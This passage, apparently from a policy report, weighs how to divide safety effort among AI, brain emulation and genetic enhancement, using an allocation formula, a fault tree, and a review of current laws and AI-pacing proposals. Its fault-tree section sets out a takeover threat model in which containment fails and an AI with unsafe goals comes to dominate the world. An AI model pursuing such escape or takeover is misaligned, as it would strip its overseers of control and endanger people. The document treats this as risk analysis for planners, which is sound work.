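This order avoids some of the spillover problem. Partial emulations would be less dangerous if studying the brain could no longer improve AI, or if governments were watching closely enough to keep companies from using the results. But this order requires AI good enough to solve the remaining problems in neuroscience and safe enough to trust with them. Developers would also have to hold off on improving that AI for the year or more that emulation might take, even though each could gain an advantage by improving it.

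AI could help genetic enhancement too, by improving polygenic scores and working out how to put the right chemical marks on the DNA of laboratory-grown eggs. It might even find a way to enhance adults, which would matter more because it would remove the 20-year wait.

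## Planning when the route is uncertain

AI is by far the most likely route, but a government or grant-maker needs to know more than that to decide how to divide its effort. A route that probably won't come first may still deserve some money if it is dangerous and hardly anyone is working on its risks. How much work remains also depends on existing laws, which cover some routes but hardly apply to others.

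### A rule for dividing effort

For any route, the value of extra effort is roughly

P × D × R

where P is the chance that the route comes first, D is the chance of disaster if it does, and R is the share of that danger the extra effort would remove. The numbers in this table are invented, and each row is for another $10 million of spending.

| Spending | P | D | R | Reduction in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
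| AI | 95% | 20% | 0.01% | 19 in a million |
| Emulation, first $10 million | 2% | 20% | 1% | 40 in a million |
| Emulation, second $10 million | 2% | 20% | 0.5% | 20 in a million |
| Emulation, third $10 million | 2% | 20% | 0.25% | 10 in a million |
| Genetic enhancement, first $10 million | 1% | 2% | 1% | 2 in a million |

In this example, AI is almost fifty times as likely as emulation to come first, but the first $10 million does more good if spent on emulation because it removes a hundred times as large a share of that route's danger. The second $10 million does about the same good on either route, and the third is better spent on AI. Genetic enhancement gets nothing because, although it is as neglected as emulation, it is unlikely to come first and unlikely to end in disaster if it does.

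A large error in P changes the sensible budget by a much smaller factor. If emulation's chance of coming first were 20% instead of 2%, the value in each emulation row would be ten times as large. But because returns halve with each additional $10 million, the budget would rise only from $20 million to $50 million.

R is harder to estimate than P, and forecasts usually leave it out. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official can learn little from a 20% forecast of an event about whether a policy would change its likelihood. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the expected date of AGI would change under different investments or diplomatic agreements.

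A crude substitute is to count people. If one more person's effect is inversely proportional to the number already working on a problem, and D is the same for both routes, then emulation is the better choice as long as AI safety has more than 47.5 times as many people (95 ÷ 2). With about 3,000 people in AI safety, emulation remains the better choice until about 60 people are working on its dangers. The assumption about one more person's effect fails when almost nobody is working on a problem, since a field is sometimes empty because nobody knows what useful work to do there.

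Most preparation for strong genetic enhancement could wait until the first births, but emulation might give only months of warning. People would still need rules for emulation if it arrived soon after AGI, so P for emulation should be the chance that it arrives while those rules matter, which is larger than the chance that it comes first.

### What a fault tree can tell a planner

P and D are each the result of many smaller events. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, set these out as a fault tree, a kind of diagram that engineers use for nuclear power plants. It starts from a disaster and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Their disaster is a superintelligence that gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world and then causes a global catastrophe. Six things all have to be true:

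- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible;
- someone builds a "seed AI" that can start the process;
- containment fails;
- people's attempts to give the AI safe goals fail;
- the AI doesn't make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

The seed AI can be an AI of new design, a whole brain emulation or something else. Emulation has three stages, and it fails if any of them fails. An AI of new design needs only one of several approaches, including neuromorphic AI, to work.

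The diagram helps show which routes a measure would affect. Blocking brain scans closes one branch, while better containment helps with any kind of seed AI. A measure can also work better on some routes than on others. Barrett and Baum suggest that boards reviewing risky research might be good at stopping neuromorphic AI, which could need a large dedicated project, but poor at stopping an intelligence that emerged from the internet.

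The tree treats each of its six conditions as either true or false, without probabilities. Adding probabilities would require estimating how the conditions depend on each other, as well as how likely each one is. If each condition had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.8^6, or about 26%. But a race between companies could make several of the failures likely at once, and the chance of catastrophe could then be as high as 80%, even with the same six figures.

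Uncertainty about the structure can matter even more. Barrett and Baum label some junctions "AND/OR?" because they don't know whether one safety measure would be enough or developers would need all of them. One such junction joins four kinds of measure that developers could build in before launch. If each has an independent 30% chance of failing and any one is enough, the chance of overall failure is 0.3^4, or 0.8%. If all four are necessary, it is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%. Finding out which case is true would help a planner far more than refining the 30% estimate.

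The model also leaves out self-expanding industry and the possibility that someone who wants a catastrophe controls an obedient AI. It includes enhanced people only as a safeguard, since they might keep up with a slow takeoff. Because the diagram has no timeline, it can't show that a half-finished emulation project might give AI companies what they need to build neuromorphic AI.

### What present laws cover

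California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act require developers of large AI models to manage serious risks and report serious incidents, among other duties. None of them mentions brain emulation, and no law anywhere appears to be written specifically for it.

SB 53 probably wouldn't apply to an emulation by accident either. It covers models trained on a broad set of data with more than 10^26 operations, whereas an emulation gets its abilities from a scan. A regulator might argue that an emulation trains itself as it learns from experience. A detailed brain model needs very roughly 3 × 10^17 operations for each second of experience, so it would reach the threshold after

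10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 330 million seconds

or more than ten years of its own life. A compressed emulation is more likely to count, because engineers would train a neural network to make it.

The EU's law is broader. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, a definition that would plausibly include an emulation. The European Commission can also classify a general-purpose model as a systemic risk on grounds other than the computing power used to train it. But the law exempts models built solely for scientific research, and the first emulations might well qualify.

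Even if the law applied, it would protect people from the emulation without protecting the emulation itself. *Futures with Digital Minds* notes that the Act doesn't mention computer systems capable of subjective experience, and reports no known government plan for them as of 2025. This gap may matter for other AI before it matters for emulations, since the experts surveyed for the paper thought machine-learning systems were the most likely to be the first digital minds. In legal scholarship, *The Outline of Personhood Law Regarding Artificial Intelligences and Emulated Human Entities* (2013) considers what would follow from giving AIs and emulations the rights of persons.

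The law is somewhat closer to covering the scan. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2024) defines neural data as data on the structure of the nervous system as well as its activity, so a map of someone's synapses would qualify. An emulation running years after that person's death is harder to fit within the draft, because the technology no longer has a nervous system to act on. UNESCO's summary of the final version, which its 194 member states adopted in November 2025, doesn't mention emulation.

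A person who leaves their brain to science today could end up as the basis of an emulation they never agreed to. A similar problem already exists on a smaller scale with brain recordings. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose AI models trained on such recordings. Some of the recordings are decades old and come from patients and volunteers in clinical research. Developers now combine them with data from commercial headsets and use them for purposes nobody foresaw, under rules that the paper calls fragmented and unclear.

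UNESCO's recommendation is more directly useful for brain–computer interfaces. It says employers should use neurotechnology only with workers who have freely opted in, and nobody should use it to improve the performance of healthy children. A country that followed the second rule would not let healthy children grow up connected to a computer, which might be the only way for a brain to make full use of the connection. But the recommendation isn't binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*. It also lets each country decide which kinds of enhancement are acceptable. It could still lead to binding law, since UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired the EU's AI Act.

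Genetic enhancement faces the strictest rules, but they mostly concern editing. Many countries, including the United States, forbid or effectively prevent doctors from starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A ban on editing doesn't cover embryo selection, which changes no DNA, even if technicians repeat it for ten generations in a dish. Other laws, such as Britain's ban on treating patients with laboratory-grown eggs or sperm, may cover repeated selection. No law specifically covers self-expanding industry, although planning, mining and pollution rules would slow it down.

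### Measures that help on more than one route

Some measures, such as defences against engineered pathogens, are useful whichever route comes first. Secure computers protect AI models from theft now and could protect emulated people from it later.

The ability to respond quickly also helps when the route is uncertain. Sarma and colleagues compare preparing for AGI to preparing for a war over Taiwan, since military planners prepare for that war without first agreeing on how likely it is. They recommend keeping several options open and tracking many indicators at once, because yearly assessments would be too slow if AI advances quickly. An office that tracked AI this way could also track neuroscience and robot production at little extra cost.

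Review boards could also cover several routes. Barrett and Baum's example is the US health department's review of biomedical research that someone could misuse. The result affects whether the department funds a project and what precautions the researchers must take. A similar board could ask emulation projects how they would keep partial results away from AI companies. But it would have no authority in other countries and might never hear of a secret project.

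Other measures help mainly with one route. Alignment research applies mainly to AI, though some of it would carry over to heavily modified emulations. Limits on training runs would not prevent an emulation made from a scan. Consent rules for brain scans matter only for emulation, and long-term health studies of selected or edited children matter only for genetic enhancement.

When one route is much more likely than the others, a measure that helps on every route is only slightly better than one that helps equally on the likely route alone. Suppose D is 20% on every route and P is 95% for AI. A measure that removes 0.1% of the danger on the AI route alone lowers total risk by 190 in a million. One that does the same on every route lowers it by 200 in a million, about 5% more. Someone who expects AI to come first should therefore support biosecurity and computer security because they work well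 against dangers from AI, and treat their value on other routes as a small bonus.

### What pacing AI would do to the other routes

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). A week later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defined pacing as moderating when developers build AIs above a set level of ability.

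Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more detailed proposal in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for outside evaluators inside every leading company, then common limits among democracies, then an attempt at global coordination. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two for alignment research before models reach critical levels of ability, but he didn't propose to halt training. At the end of that month, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

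*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to Parekh's newsletter post on the essay, *AI* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and adopted its own 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

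A waiting period sets a minimum cycle time. With a 90-day wait, the loop can repeat at most about four times a year, and with a 14-day wait about 26 times. If every round doubled research ability, four rounds would multiply it by 16 and 26 rounds by about 67 million. The second figure isn't realistic for now, because two weeks is too short to train a much better model, but a 14-day wait would do little to restrain a loop that had become very fast. Companies could also keep using their previous model for research while they waited, so even a 90-day wait would slow progress without stopping it.

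None of this gives a slower route much chance of coming first. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each year. The chance that it hasn't arrived by the end of 2048, about when an optimist might expect a human emulation, is 0.7%. Delaying AGI by two years raises that to 1.2%. If the yearly chance is 5%, the same delay raises it from 32% to 36%. Only a much longer halt would change which comes first, and Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

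The wording of the rules could have a larger effect than the length of the delay. In December, a California senator introduced SB 27, which would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers spend on AI research and impose a waiting period, though the bill doesn't yet give figures for either. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer could sell a new model to customers during the wait but couldn't use it to automate its own AI research. A neuroscience laboratory could therefore use the newest model to trace neurons before its developer could use it to design a successor. That would help emulation catch up a little, whether or not anyone intended it. But a slowdown in AI as a whole would hold emulation back too, because much of the remaining work depends on AI.

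SB 27 also exempts models trained with 10^25 operations or fewer. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and think that, quite optimistically, it might gain a year or so. But they worry that companies would simply do their research with smaller models. The exemption would especially help anyone who could use lessons from the brain to get more ability out of less training, so a rule meant to slow AI could encourage neuromorphic AI. A limit based on what a system can do would avoid this problem, but ability is harder to measure than computing power.

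### Observations that should shift effort

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to choose concrete triggers in advance. The first item below uses two of their examples, and the others follow from the obstacles on each route.

- AI does more than half of AI research, or finishes software projects of several weeks on its own. Planners should then drop assumptions of a long wait for AGI and move money from projects that need decades to measures that work within months.
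- AI progress slows for two years while companies keep adding chips, or governments agree on an enforceable halt that seems likely to last for decades. Either would justify much more work on emulation and genetic enhancement.
- An emulated worm or fly learns as the living animal does and passes agreed tests. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that no standard tests exist yet, and that they should cover behaviour in a body and reactions to deliberate disturbances. A success would make laws on human emulation urgent.
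- Someone orders thousands of microscopes suitable for scanning brains. This should also shift effort to emulation, even if the brain models still don't work.
- Researchers reliably put the right chemical marks on the DNA of laboratory-grown human eggs. Regulators would then need rules for repeated embryo selection as well as for editing.
- Healthy people with implants do clearly better work than colleagues who use the same AI through a screen. Protection against pressure from employers would then need the force of law.
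- Robot factories double their own capacity within a year without extra human workers. Limits on energy, land and weapons production would then deserve more attention than further work on what any machine wants.
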